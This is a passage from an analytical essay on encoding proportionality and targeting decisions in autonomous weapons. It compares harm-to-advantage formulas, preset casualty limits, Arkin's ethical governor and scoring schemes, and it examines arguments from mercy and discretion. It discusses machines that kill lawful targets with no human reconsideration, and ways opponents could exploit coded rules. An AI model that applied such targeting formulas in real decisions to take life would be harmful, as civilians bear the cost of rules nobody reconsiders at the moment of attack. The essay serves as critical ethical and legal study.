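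The inequality in the 2022 test points the right way. Substituting 1/W for H gives A(d) × W(d) ≥ 1/p, which uses the same product as the 2023 test for minimal harm. The inequality printed in 2023 is therefore almost certainly a slip rather than a different view of the law. Still, a programmer who copied it would build a weapon that approves pointless attacks and blocks important ones.

The welfare scale has two problems even with the inequality corrected. An attack that is certain to kill ten people has an expected welfare of 0.1. An attack equally likely to kill one person or nineteen also kills ten on average, but its expected welfare is about 0.53, so the program would rate it more than five times better for civilians. An outcome with no deaths would also require dividing by zero. A designer can avoid both problems by using expected harm directly, as the 2022 version does.

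### Four guns beside a block of flats

Suppose four enemy guns beside a block of flats are shelling a bridge that an army needs. A heavy bomb would destroy all four. If the residents are in the cellar, it would kill 4 of them, and if they are upstairs, it would kill 20. Both are equally likely, so the expected number of deaths is 12. A pair of missiles would destroy two or three guns, with equal probability, and kill 5 residents on average. A small drone would destroy one gun and kill 1 resident on average.

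One headquarters staff gives 20 points for each of the four guns destroyed. Another gives 80 points for destroying all four, 30 for three, 10 for two and 5 for one, because it reasons that even one surviving gun can make the bridge dangerous.

| Option | Expected deaths | First staff: advantage | First staff: deaths per point | Second staff: advantage | Second staff: deaths per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
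| Bomb | 12 | 80 | 0.15 | 80 | 0.15 |
| Missiles | 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Drone | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.20 |

With the first staff's scores, all three options are proportionate when p is 0.16. At 0.12 the bomb is no longer proportionate, at 0.07 only the drone is, and at 0.04 none of them are.

With the second staff's scores, all three options fail at 0.12. At 0.16 only the bomb passes, although it would kill the most people. The bomb also has the lowest ratio of deaths to points, so it passes the test for minimal harm. The drone would kill eleven fewer people but fails the test. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because the law doesn't require commanders to sacrifice too much advantage to reduce harm. The second staff's view of the bridge is also sensible. But a soldier told that the program had minimised civilian harm would not expect it to have chosen the bomb.

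The coefficient p is a number of deaths per point of advantage, so it means nothing until someone has defined how advantage is scored. Doubling every advantage score has the same effect as doubling p, so a government that announced a strict p but kept its scoring secret would have committed itself to very little.

Numbers also make Haque's objection clearer. If reasonable commanders' values for p ranged from 0.05 to 0.16, the law would let a commander use 0.16, while Haque would require 0.05. With the first staff's scores, the law would allow all three attacks and Haque would allow only the drone attack.

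Replacing the numbers with categories doesn't remove the difficulty. J.D. Wright has proposed grading both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, then looking up the verdict in a three-by-three grid. But as Zając points out, staffs would then have to argue about what "moderate" means.

### Where the scores come from

Zurek and colleagues recognise that their formulas do not supply the value functions. They consider these, rather than the balancing, the main difficulty, and call it "the key technical and moral challenge". They suggest two ways of obtaining the functions. Experts could write a formula based on the weapon and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings nearby, or people could score many example outcomes and a learning algorithm could extend the pattern to new ones.

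They also assume that the legal rules already reflect the ethics of using such weapons, or violence in general. The bathing soldier is a counterexample. Killing him harms no civilian, so the attack passes the proportionality test whatever the value of p. Kwik and colleagues had been more cautious. They described the model as covering only the law, and left each armed force to add its own ethical and political requirements.

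If human judges supply the scores, it matters how much they agree. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested this in *Unreliable protection* (2020) with 289 academics from eleven countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople. Everyone read short descriptions of two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small airbase. Those who considered the target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only without any risk to human life, permissible up to a number of deaths they named, or permissible with almost any number of deaths. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

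The experts understood the principle, but the numbers they named were far apart. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the laypeople did and, unlike the laypeople, consistently accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase. According to the summary in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, the median limit for the headquarters was 125 civilian deaths among the academics and 50 among the officers. The 25th and 75th percentile answers were 450 deaths apart among the academics and 183 apart among the officers. Even the academics' 40th and 60th percentile answers were 100 deaths apart. The Americans in both expert groups accepted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less with one another.

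The researchers also varied details that should make no difference, such as the order of the two targets and whether participants had seen a number beforehand. The academics were no better than the laypeople at resisting these influences, but the officers showed no significant bias. Statman and colleagues conclude that the rule does not reliably protect civilians, even when armies try to follow it. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, adds that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give any practical guidance.

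The experiment probably overstates how much commanders would disagree in a real operation, where they would share intelligence, a plan and legal advice. Someone who knows only that the target is the main headquarters has to guess how much its loss would weaken the enemy, and different guesses lead to different limits. But people scoring brief descriptions of outcomes to train a value function would have to guess in much the same way. A designer could use the median of their answers, but they would still disagree, and the median would depend on whether the designer had asked academics or officers.

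It would also depend on their politics. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) showed each of 331 lawyers and legal academics one of sixteen versions of a plan for a targeted killing, which combined four levels of importance with four levels of harm. Approval rose with the importance of the goal and fell with the harm, as the law would suggest. But hawks had a 91 per cent probability of judging a plan proportionate, compared with 78 per cent for centrists and 52 per cent for doves. The study found no sign that importance or harm affected hawks and doves differently, so in the model's terms the two groups seem to disagree about p.

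### Limits set in advance

Zając accepts that no software short of human-level intelligence can judge whether harm is excessive, but he doesn't think software needs to. He divides the judgement into estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Software already helps with the estimate, which he regards as mostly a physics problem. People can often make the other two judgements hours or even days before the strike.

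The safest of his three proposals is to use autonomous weapons where there are no civilians. That covers almost all air combat, most naval combat, and some fighting in deserts, jungles and fortified zones. Expected civilian harm is then close to zero, so the value of p hardly matters.

Where civilians may be present, a commander could limit the number of civilian deaths accepted for each target. A staff might decide that a railway junction is worth at most three. On arrival, the weapon would estimate the harm and attack only if the estimate was within the limit. Human pilots already carry out strikes under such instructions. Zając suspects that a pilot may lower the estimate out of a wish for the strike to go ahead, a motive that a program lacks. The limit has to expire when the situation changes. A railway junction will probably be as important tomorrow as it is today, but a house at the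 centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour.

American planners have used similar figures, called non-combatant casualty cut-off values, to decide when a strike needs a more senior commander's approval. An autonomous weapon without a radio link could not refer a strike to a commander for a second look, so it would have to treat the same figure as a final limit.

Zając's most disputed proposal extends the limits to whole classes of target. Every few days, military staff would decide how many civilian deaths to accept for destroying, say, any tank in a given sector. These "price tags", as he calls them, reflect only the minimum value of destroying a working tank, which is that the enemy has one fewer. A weapon can't tell that a particular tank is blocking a vital road, so the staff must leave out that extra advantage, and the limit will be stricter than the one a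 well-informed commander might set.

The legal scholar Markus Wagner argues that nobody can know beforehand how much destroying a radar will be worth at a particular moment. Zając replies that an estimate made a few hours earlier is often good enough, and that armies already rely on such estimates when they fire artillery or torpedoes. Louise Doswald-Beck, another lawyer, objects that nobody can say a factory is worth x civilians. Zając agrees that no one could defend an exact figure such as 241. But he thinks we can tell that some numbers are clearly too high and others clearly low enough, and that otherwise nobody could apply the proportionality rule.

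That reply is convincing for a limit so low that almost everyone would accept it, but less convincing for a limit people would dispute. Even a low limit has weaknesses when a weapon applies it repeatedly. If an army accepts up to two deaths per tank and destroys 200 tanks in villages, it may kill 400 civilians without once exceeding the limit, and nobody will have judged whether the total was acceptable. The staff could cap the total, but they would then have to choose that number too. The enemy may also work out the limit. If a drone spares any tank whose destruction would probably kill more than two civilians, tank crews have a reason to park beside crowded houses.

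Maathuis (2026) criticises existing computer tools because they often treat proportionality as a fixed threshold or a simple trade-off and fail to capture how the judgement changes over time and from place to place. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that relying too heavily on such tools could displace human judgement and make civilian harm seem normal. Staff officers might eventually stop asking whether an attack is justified and check only that the estimated harm is under the limit.

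Zając sees nothing inhuman in following a formula that competent people have drafted carefully, and he compares it to the rules for emergency triage and for distributing COVID vaccines. The comparison supports his claim that a rule can be fairer than one person's intuition. But triage rules distribute help among patients who all need it, while a proportionality formula sets how many civilians an army is prepared to kill for its own purposes. Those civilians have no say in the formula and gain nothing from it.

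### Counting everything in lives

Winter hopes to solve the problem of units. He considers proportionality a utilitarian principle, which judges acts by whether their good consequences outweigh the bad. He therefore proposes adapting the calculus that Jeremy Bentham devised in the eighteenth century for weighing pleasures against pains. Following a suggestion by Michael Newton and Larry May, he would restate military advantage as lives saved and injuries prevented, so that both sides of the comparison use the same unit. The calculus would also account for how severe, lasting and probable each effect is, and how many people it affects.

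Policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and officers would set the weights before a war, when they were safe and could think calmly. Winter hopes states would agree to give civilian harm more weight than the law now requires.

He acknowledges that critics accuse utilitarianism of sacrificing the few for the many, and that Walzer doubted anyone could find a stable measure of the values at stake in war. He replies that the proportionality rule is utilitarian whether we like it or not, and that governments already put figures on human life. In 2016, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $9.6 million.

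But the legal rule differs from Bentham's principle. Winter describes an attack as disproportionate once the harm outweighs the gain, whereas the Protocol forbids only excessive harm and so may permit an attack that kills somewhat more people than it saves. A utilitarian would also count every enemy soldier's death as a loss, while under the proportionality rule the deaths of soldiers under attack don't count. Bentham's calculus would therefore be a new rule. It might be a better one, but states would have to adopt it on its merits rather than as a technical version of existing law.

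Lives saved are a workable measure for some attacks. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, military staff can estimate roughly how many people destroying it would save. Zając notes that commanders can rarely make such an estimate. Capturing a hill, for example, may shorten a war or make no difference to it. Winter himself describes how a German commission on self-driving cars declined to write a general rule for choosing between one life and another. The commission wanted the car to return control to the driver in such cases, but a drone with a jammed radio link cannot hand control back to its operator.

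### What a lawful ratio leaves out

If governments did agree on the scales and on p, a program could determine that an attack expected to kill four civilians was proportionate. The result would be the same for four children, four old men, or four villagers whom fighters had forced to stand beside their guns. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso believes that children's lives should count for more. Zając rejects this, because he fears that armies that rank civilians will come to treat some of them as legitimate targets. The German commission also barred manufacturers from giving weight to age or gender. There are good reasons to count every civilian equally, but a designer who does so still takes a side in a moral disagreement.

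The proportionality rule is usually read as protecting only civilians, so a wounded enemy soldier lying among comrades who are still fighting doesn't count in the calculation, even though deliberately targeting him is forbidden. Zając defends this reading, arguing that an army's wounded should not protect the positions they lie in. But a program that followed it would give the same score to two attacks that differed only in whether they would kill him.

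A ratio of harm to advantage also doesn't show who bears the risk. The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs notes that NATO kept its pilots at high altitude for their own safety during its 1999 air campaign against Serbia, which increased the danger to civilians on the ground. The proportionality test takes the altitude as given and covers only whether the resulting harm is excessive. The duty to take precautions does apply to the choice of altitude, but it requires only what is feasible, and armies consider the safety of their own forces when they decide what is feasible.

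The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks it is morally wrong for a country to value its own soldiers' lives above those of enemy civilians, and that it should weigh them at roughly one to one. Zając applies this limit to an American captain who came under fire with two of his men wounded. After trying other ways to force people out of a building, the captain fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside, and killed them both. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, Hurka's limit would barely permit the attack. If there had been two mothers with two children each, it would have required the captain to let his men die or find a more dangerous way to save them.

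An autonomous weapon has no crew to protect, so it can fly lower, wait longer or let the enemy shoot first, and the attacker risks only the machine. Zając expects this to prevent many civilian deaths, but it will do so only if the designer assigns a low value to the machine's survival. An army with a few expensive drones may be unwilling to accept that. If the designer instead copies the limits used for piloted aircraft, the weapon may kill civilians by following rules meant to protect a crew.

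The formulas also don't depend on whether the war is just. If an invading army needs the bridge, its staff can still award 80 points for silencing the guns, and the bomb that kills twelve residents will pass the same test.

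## From a lawful option to a decision to fire

After the legal filter removes the options the law forbids, a program still needs an instruction for choosing among the rest, which include doing nothing. Two published designs contain very different instructions, and neither follows from the law.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed the earlier design with funding from the US Army. *Ronald C. Arkin*, Park's synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, describes the aim as an "artificial conscience" that would, for example, stop a robot from using lethal force against children. When other software proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a group of men, the ethical governor reviews the proposal and either passes it to the weapons or blocks it. Arkin named the governor after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within a safe speed.

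The governor applies written rules, each with a description for people and a logical formula for the machine. Prohibitions taken from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing one requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory. They can add prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a marked zone, and they supply the obligations, which define when the robot must attack.

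The governor checks each proposal in a fixed order.

1. Authority. Someone must have authorised lethal force, the attack must be militarily necessary, and specific people must have accepted responsibility for what the robot does.
2. Certainty. The sensors supply a label, such as "combatant", and a measure of how certain it is. The certainty must reach a threshold that people set before the mission. If it falls short, the robot can move to get a better view.
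3. Prohibitions. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly troops to take a prisoner.
4. Obligations. At least one obligation must apply. If none does, the robot holds its fire and continues its mission.
5. Harm. The governor looks for a weapon and a release point that would keep the harm acceptable. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

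The harm calculation begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The program tries every release point from which that weapon would work, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. It then checks a table that sets five levels of military necessity against four levels of collateral damage. The table allows no collateral damage at the lowest level of necessity and even heavy damage at the highest. If the harm is too great, the program tries a less effective weapon. The values in the table were hypothetical. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) reproduced the conclusion of an earlier report in which Arkin called the project's first steps "very preliminary".

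### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team tested a prototype on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. For the demonstration, the other software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it may fire. One prohibition applies whenever the program has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The team had classed the cemetery as a landmark, so the governor blocks the attack.

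Most people would approve of that result, but the program spared the soldiers because of where they were, not because they were burying someone. If they had held the funeral in an open field, the prohibition would not have applied, and under an order to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, the program would have moved on to the harm calculation. The prohibition is also broader than the law, which protects historic monuments and places of worship but doesn't protect soldiers just because they are near one.

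In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out an attack, and the mission's orders include the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares the hospital and the flats but could kill people in the taxi. The table allows a little collateral damage at this level of necessity, so the drone is permitted to attack.

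The Hellfire missiles would have been much safer for the taxi. In the simulation they endangered civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. But each missile had only a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, against 90 per cent for the bomb. As Arkin's team wrote it, the algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and stops as soon as a weapon's best release point is acceptable, so it would never have reached the missiles. The governor minimised the harm from the bomb but did not compare weapons to find the least harmful attack.

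### Rules of engagement as coded ethics

Let o1 to om be the obligations and f1 to fn the prohibitions. The governor's checks on the rules let an attack through only if

(o1 or o2 or … or om) and not (f1 or f2 or … or fn).

Adding an obligation can therefore only permit more attacks, and adding a prohibition can only block more. The formula does not weigh one rule against another. A single broad obligation, such as "attack all enemy forces", satisfies the first half of the formula for every enemy target, however narrow the other obligations are.

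The governor blocks prohibited attacks and any attack that no order requires. This makes it stricter than the law. It also means the rules of engagement have to specify more than they usually do, because the governor can't act on an order that only permits an attack. A staff officer who wants the drone to attack any convoys at all has to write that it must attack them.

The officer then has to think of every convoy that a decent soldier would let pass, such as one taking soldiers home an hour before a ceasefire, and write a prohibition for each. The design's moral content is mostly in these orders, because the governor will enforce a callous order as reliably as a humane one, as long as it is lawful.

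### Ranking attacks by military advantage

The model by Zurek and colleagues contains no obligations. If several options pass the legal tests, the program chooses the one with the greatest military advantage, because the researchers assume that commanders prefer the most useful lawful attack. This choice would seldom arise, because their test for minimal harm, as printed, passes only the option with the best combined score for military advantage and civilian welfare, so several could pass only if they tied.

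Whether the weapon attacks depends more on the commander's goals. The commander can set minimum scores for overall advantage, for particular kinds of advantage such as ground gained, and for civilian welfare. The program drops any attack that scores below any of these minimums, even a proportionate attack that harms civilians as little as possible. Zurek and colleagues give the example of an attack whose advantage would be too small to justify fighting. But doing nothing gains no advantage, so once a lawful attack meets the minimums, nothing else in the program makes it hold fire.

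Arkin's design requires an order before an attack that is lawful but not obligatory can go ahead, while the other design lets the attack go ahead unless it falls short of a minimum score.

### Would a law-abiding robot have shot the girl?

Discussing the girl with the goats in Freethink's *Should war robots have "license to kill?"*, Paul Scharre says that a robot programmed to comply perfectly with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl". Both designs can be used to test this claim.

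Suppose a drone, rather than Scharre's team, had been watching the mountain. His claim is strongest if the drone's sensors had established that the girl was directing fighters towards American troops, and if the law imposes no duty to capture her. Under those assumptions, she would be a lawful target until she finished her report.

Under Arkin's design, she is assumed to pass the certainty check and no prohibition from the law of war protects her, so the result depends on the orders. Nothing in Scharre's account suggests that his team had orders to kill anyone who found it. Without such orders, the governor would block the attack and the drone would continue its patrol. If a staff officer had written "enemy scouts must be engaged", the program would calculate the harm to bystanders, detect nobody near her, and fire.

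In the model by Zurek and colleagues, the legal filter also allows the attack. Her own death presumably doesn't count as incidental harm, since she is the target, so the proportionality test is easy to pass. Suppose silencing her is worth 10 points of military advantage. The drone fires if the commander has set a minimum of 5, but not if the minimum is 20.

| Program | Instruction beyond the legal filter | Result |
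|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | No order concerning scouts | Holds fire |
| Ethical governor | "Enemy scouts must be engaged" | Fires |
| Ranking by advantage | Minimum of 5 points | Fires |
| Ranking by advantage | Minimum of 20 points | Holds fire |
| Legal filter alone | "Attack every lawful target" | Fires |

All five programs comply with the law, so Scharre's statement is wrong as stated. The law doesn't require anyone to shoot the girl, and a robot that never fired at anybody would comply with the rules of targeting. His statement is true only of a robot that also has an objective or an order that calls for shooting her.

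Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, warn that autonomous weapons could use all the force the law permits, all the time. The warning is reasonable, because armies buy weapons to destroy enemy forces, and "attack every lawful target" is an easy objective to write. In a shorter piece, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, they describe the law as a ceiling on harm and the harm that armies do as a lower "floor". The gap between them consists of lawful attacks that nobody carried out, and a weapon with that objective would close it.

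Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that states plan to build weapons that hold back when they could lawfully fire. But a weapon can hold back without imitating human mercy. Arkin's governor would hold fire whenever its orders didn't cover the situation, and even a mission boundary makes a weapon spare some lawful targets. The danger Shany and Shereshevsky describe comes from the choice of objective, which armies can change.

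### Three ways to spare the child

A designer who wants the drone to spare the girl regardless of its orders could add a prohibition on firing at anyone who appears to be under fifteen. This would reverse every "fires" in the table. But it would also stop the drone from shooting a fourteen-year-old boy who is firing a machine gun at a column of refugees, even if the drone is the only weapon in range. Many people who would never shoot the girl would shoot him to stop the attack. The designer could make an exception for children who are shooting, but the drone would still spare a child who was correcting the aim of a mortar crew as it shelled a clinic.

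An opponent could also exploit the wording. A rule that forbids only attacks aimed at a child doesn't cover an attack on an ammunition lorry with a child in the cab. Forbidding any attack that would kill a child would cover this case, but the enemy could then protect every lorry by putting a child in it, even though using children as shields is illegal.

Instead of an absolute rule, the designer could subtract penalty points for features that make an attack troubling:

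score = military advantage − sum of penalties.

The drone fires only if the score is above zero. With a penalty of 50 for a child, the girl scores 10 − 50 = −40, and the drone doesn't fire. If stopping the boy with the machine gun is worth 90, he scores 40 and the drone fires. Most people would want both results. But suppose the girl's report would expose a headquarters, so stopping her is worth 60. Her score is then 10, and the drone shoots a child of five or six. Some people would accept that, but anyone who thinks a small child shouldn't die because she is useful to adults will object to weighing her life against military value.

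An enemy who wanted footage of a drone killing a child could raise her score by giving her the kind of radio that a brigade commander carries. Soldiers could also lower their own scores. If the program subtracts 20 points for a target who is unarmed and 15 for one who is alone, couriers worth less than 35 points can cross open country safely by leaving their rifles behind and travelling one at a time.

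A default of restraint avoids putting a value on lives. The drone does nothing unless an order covers the target, as in Arkin's design, and the army writes those orders narrowly. But this default can also lead to deaths. Suppose the orders list tanks, convoys and gatherings of soldiers, and the drone flies over a lone rocket launcher whose crew is about to fire on a town. Nobody thought to list launchers, so the drone flies on and the rockets kill people the drone could have saved.

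An enemy who learns what is on the list can avoid matching it. If the list defines a convoy as two or more vehicles travelling together, for example, drivers can leave ten minutes apart. The commander would naturally respond by writing broader orders, each of which permits more attacks. After a few months, the list might cover almost every enemy soldier, and the default would rarely apply.

The default is still the best starting point of the three, because a person can sometimes still order another attack after a mistaken pause, while nobody can reverse a mistaken killing. It works best when troops or an operator can deal with targets the drone doesn't attack. A drone that is a town's only defence needs broader orders, and whoever writes them has to accept a greater risk to people like the girl.

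### Killing without anyone choosing at the time

These repairs assume that someone can work out the right answer beforehand and write it down. Some critics object that even if the answer were correct, nobody would be considering the particular person at the moment of the killing.

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, make this a legal objection. Their earlier paper, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), notes that most wars are now between states and non-state groups, without clear limits in space or time. From this, they conclude that modern warfare is an exercise of executive power by states over individuals, and that administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, should apply to it.

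In administrative law, officials have a basic duty to exercise discretion properly. An official who grants licences, for example, may follow a policy but should be willing to consider whether an individual applicant is an exception. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that a state using an autonomous weapon exercises power over individuals without this kind of consideration. Their objection would apply even if the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

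One difficulty is that soldiers often act under orders. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described an order as a reason that excludes other reasons, so the person who receives it is not supposed to weigh the matter again. If he is right, armies have long had people kill without exercising much discretion. But few orders settle everything. An order to hold a crossing doesn't identify the people who will approach it, and soldiers must still refuse an order that is plainly criminal.

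A defender of the weapons can also reply that people do exercise discretion, but earlier, when they program the weapon. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that human programmers are responsible for determining what kinds of people and objects the machine will attack, although he accepts that nobody can know every target beforehand. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, question whether programming a weapon this way is the same as deciding to kill at the moment of the attack.

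The administrative comparison shows that no one has considered this girl's case. The designer has considered only scouts in general, and the commander only the valley. This is a serious objection to a weapon that patrols a village, but a much weaker one to a weapon that attacks missiles at sea, where there is no individual case to consider. The legal argument is also an argument for developing the law, since armies have not generally accepted that administrative law governs their decisions to shoot.

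### The ability not to shoot

In *What's so bad about killer robots?*, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus treats these weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made. His *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) distinguishes the programmer's "macro-choice" to attack enemy combatants from the machine's "micro-choice" of one combatant over another. He doesn't think the micro-choice violates anyone's dignity, because death in war is often just as arbitrary. For example, an artillery crew that fires at enemy positions doesn't choose which soldier the shell will kill.

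He is troubled that nobody can change the decision once the weapon is on its way. Soldiers have often refused to fire, even under orders, and he regards this ability to refuse as central to human agency. An autonomous weapon will kill once it has selected a target. According to Park, Arkin instead cited studies of soldiers' reluctance to shoot to kill as evidence of a problem for military effectiveness.

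One objection Leveringhaus considers is that enemy soldiers have no right not to be attacked, so it may not matter whether anyone can spare them. He answers that killing someone can be permissible and still undesirable, and that pity and mercy are good reasons not to do it. Critics might also say that modern weapons removed most opportunities for mercy long ago. He agrees that a bomber crew at 15,000 feet has few, but points out that someone on board still has to release the bomb. If an operator's chance to intervene is very small, he is willing to conclude that many existing weapons are worse than people think.

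The remaining objection is that a large enough reduction in deaths could outweigh the argument, since it doesn't rest on the target's rights. Leveringhaus accepts this. He claims only that replacing human agency involves a loss, and that supporters of the weapons have to show a humanitarian gain large enough to justify that loss.

Shany and Shereshevsky develop the argument with another of Walzer's examples. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but said he held fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, but he saw a man holding up his trousers as "visibly a fellow-creature".

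A designer would be very unlikely to list trousers among the features that should stop an attack. The trousers mattered because they changed how Orwell saw the man. A designer could add a rule about half-dressed soldiers after reading Orwell's account, but another soldier might hold fire for a different reason, such as a song or a letter.

Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, whatever the motive. As long as a person can still decide not to fire, even on a whim, the targeted soldier can hope to live. They regard the belief that one's fate is not already settled as part of human dignity. In their view, an operator who can decline a computer's recommendation keeps enough choice to meet this concern, even if that choice is constrained.

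Their emphasis on whim makes the argument vulnerable. A designer could have the drone generate a random number before each attack and spare one lawful target in ten. The outcome would be uncertain and every target could hope, but hardly anyone would think this restored the dignity of the nine it killed. Orwell's decision seems valuable because he recognised something about the man and responded to it. Leveringhaus's appeal to pity and mercy explains this better than an appeal to open outcomes.

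### Discretion and cruelty

Discretion allows a person to be cruel as well as to spare someone. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a 2016 talk to a UN meeting of experts, Lieblich notes that supporters of the weapons point to human fear, prejudice, error and sadism. Heller adds that anyone who counts a soldier's possible compassion in favour of human control must also count against it the occasions when soldiers kill civilians on purpose.

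Armies can't give soldiers the ability to ignore an order to shoot without also giving them the ability to ignore the rule against shooting prisoners. A working legal filter blocks that unlawful attack every time. How often soldiers hold back and how often they kill unlawfully are empirical questions that Orwell's story doesn't answer.

Soldiers can also be cruel within the law. Graves didn't want to shoot the bather, but his sergeant did it. An angry soldier who was sure that the girl was directing an attack might have shot her, perhaps lawfully, even though Scharre's team would not.

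The effect of soldiers' discretion on the number of lawful killings therefore depends on which machine they are compared with. Soldiers who sometimes hold back can only reduce that number compared with a machine that attacks every lawful target, but they may increase it compared with one that attacks only people who are about to kill someone. The arguments from mercy are strongest against the more aggressive machine. The best remaining argument against the more restrained one is Lieblich and Benvenisti's, that someone should consider each person before the state kills him.

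Shany and Shereshevsky consider whether a machine could learn restraint by imitating people, but worry that it might also copy their fear, revenge and hatred. A designer can reduce that risk by writing restraint as an explicit rule, but must then foresee the situations that call for it, which Orwell did not have to do.

### How one choice becomes a policy

When Orwell held fire on the half-dressed runner, he decided only that case. He didn't have to define "half-dressed", treat the next man the same way, or explain himself to the soldiers the runner might later shoot. A designer who programs a drone to hold fire in such cases has to do all of this, because every copy of the program will apply the rule whenever its conditions are met.

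Suppose snipers see 1,000 bathing enemy soldiers during a war and spare one in ten. This saves a hundred men and does the snipers' own army almost no harm, because a bather still has a 90 per cent chance of being shot at and enemy commanders can't plan around the exceptions. If drones all follow the same rule, the army has to choose between sparing every bather and sparing none. Sparing every bather saves all 1,000, but soldiers who learn of the rule can undress whenever they hear a drone. If the drones spare none, the hundred men the snipers would have spared die too.

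The rule also has to be defensible in public. A sergeant can overlook one soldier's reluctance to shoot a naked man, but a defence ministry that programs 10,000 drones to spare such men has to justify the rule to its own troops, and it can't rely on what one soldier felt at one moment. Having to defend a policy can also improve decisions, since officials may notice unfairness that a frightened soldier would miss.

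Copying software to many drones also copies its mistakes. A sniper's misjudgement usually affects a few people, while a badly worded obligation can reach every drone in the next software update and cause the same kind of killing in several places on one day. The army can send a correction just as quickly, but only if someone recognises the mistake.

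## Whether moral judgement can be written down or learned

A designer could write a rule about half-dressed soldiers, like the one Orwell chose not to shoot, and then add a rule for each new case. Some philosophers think this list would never be complete, and that a machine working from a list could never judge morally. Since they made that argument, engineers have largely turned from writing rules to training programs on examples, which removes some of the difficulty and shifts the rest to the training.

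### The argument from codifiability

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could never remove. The legal scholar John Danaher restated their main argument in *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
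2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it counts against the weapons only if whoever or whatever makes the decisions in a war must be capable of moral judgement. Purves and his co-authors draw this further premise from just war theory.

Purves and colleagues say little in defence of premise 1. Programmers give computers step-by-step instructions, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no such instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgement requires instead, but they think computers lack all the candidates. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts on particular cases until they fit together.

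Premise 2 has more support. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further with moral particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles, because the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. The pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

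Premise 2 doesn't depend on Dancy being right. Most philosophers are not particularists, but many who believe in moral principles still think that applying them takes judgement. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, accepted that nobody can write rules of conduct that need no exceptions. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties and held that when they conflict, a person can only study the situation and form an opinion about which matters more.

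### Why written rules run out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a similar limit in law, which he called open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought careful drafting could not prevent this, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Nobody has had to weigh the child's fun against other people's quiet until someone brings a toy car to the park.

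The law of war has the same open texture. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands in front of enemy infantry "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The diplomats who wrote those words in the 1970s had not considered a soldier who gestures at a small drone with no troops behind it. A programmer who has to decide whether that gesture counts as surrender is settling a question the diplomats left open, as well as translating their rule into code.

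In *LAWS and the Law* (2022), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point describes three difficulties that face any machine meant to follow the law of war. He argues that engineers have underestimated these difficulties, but he doesn't claim that they are impossible to overcome.

One difficulty is that the law mixes different kinds of rule. Rules range from computer instructions such as "if the value is 1, write 0", which specify one condition and one act, to principles such as "treat people with respect", which cover countless acts without specifying any. Laws fall at many points between these extremes, and while some forbid or require things, others only permit them.

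The meaning of legal words also depends on who is using them and when. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. This rule could be strict or restrict almost nothing, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. Schieman compares this to telling his young son not to hit people. He means something like "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you", but he can't list the exceptions exactly.

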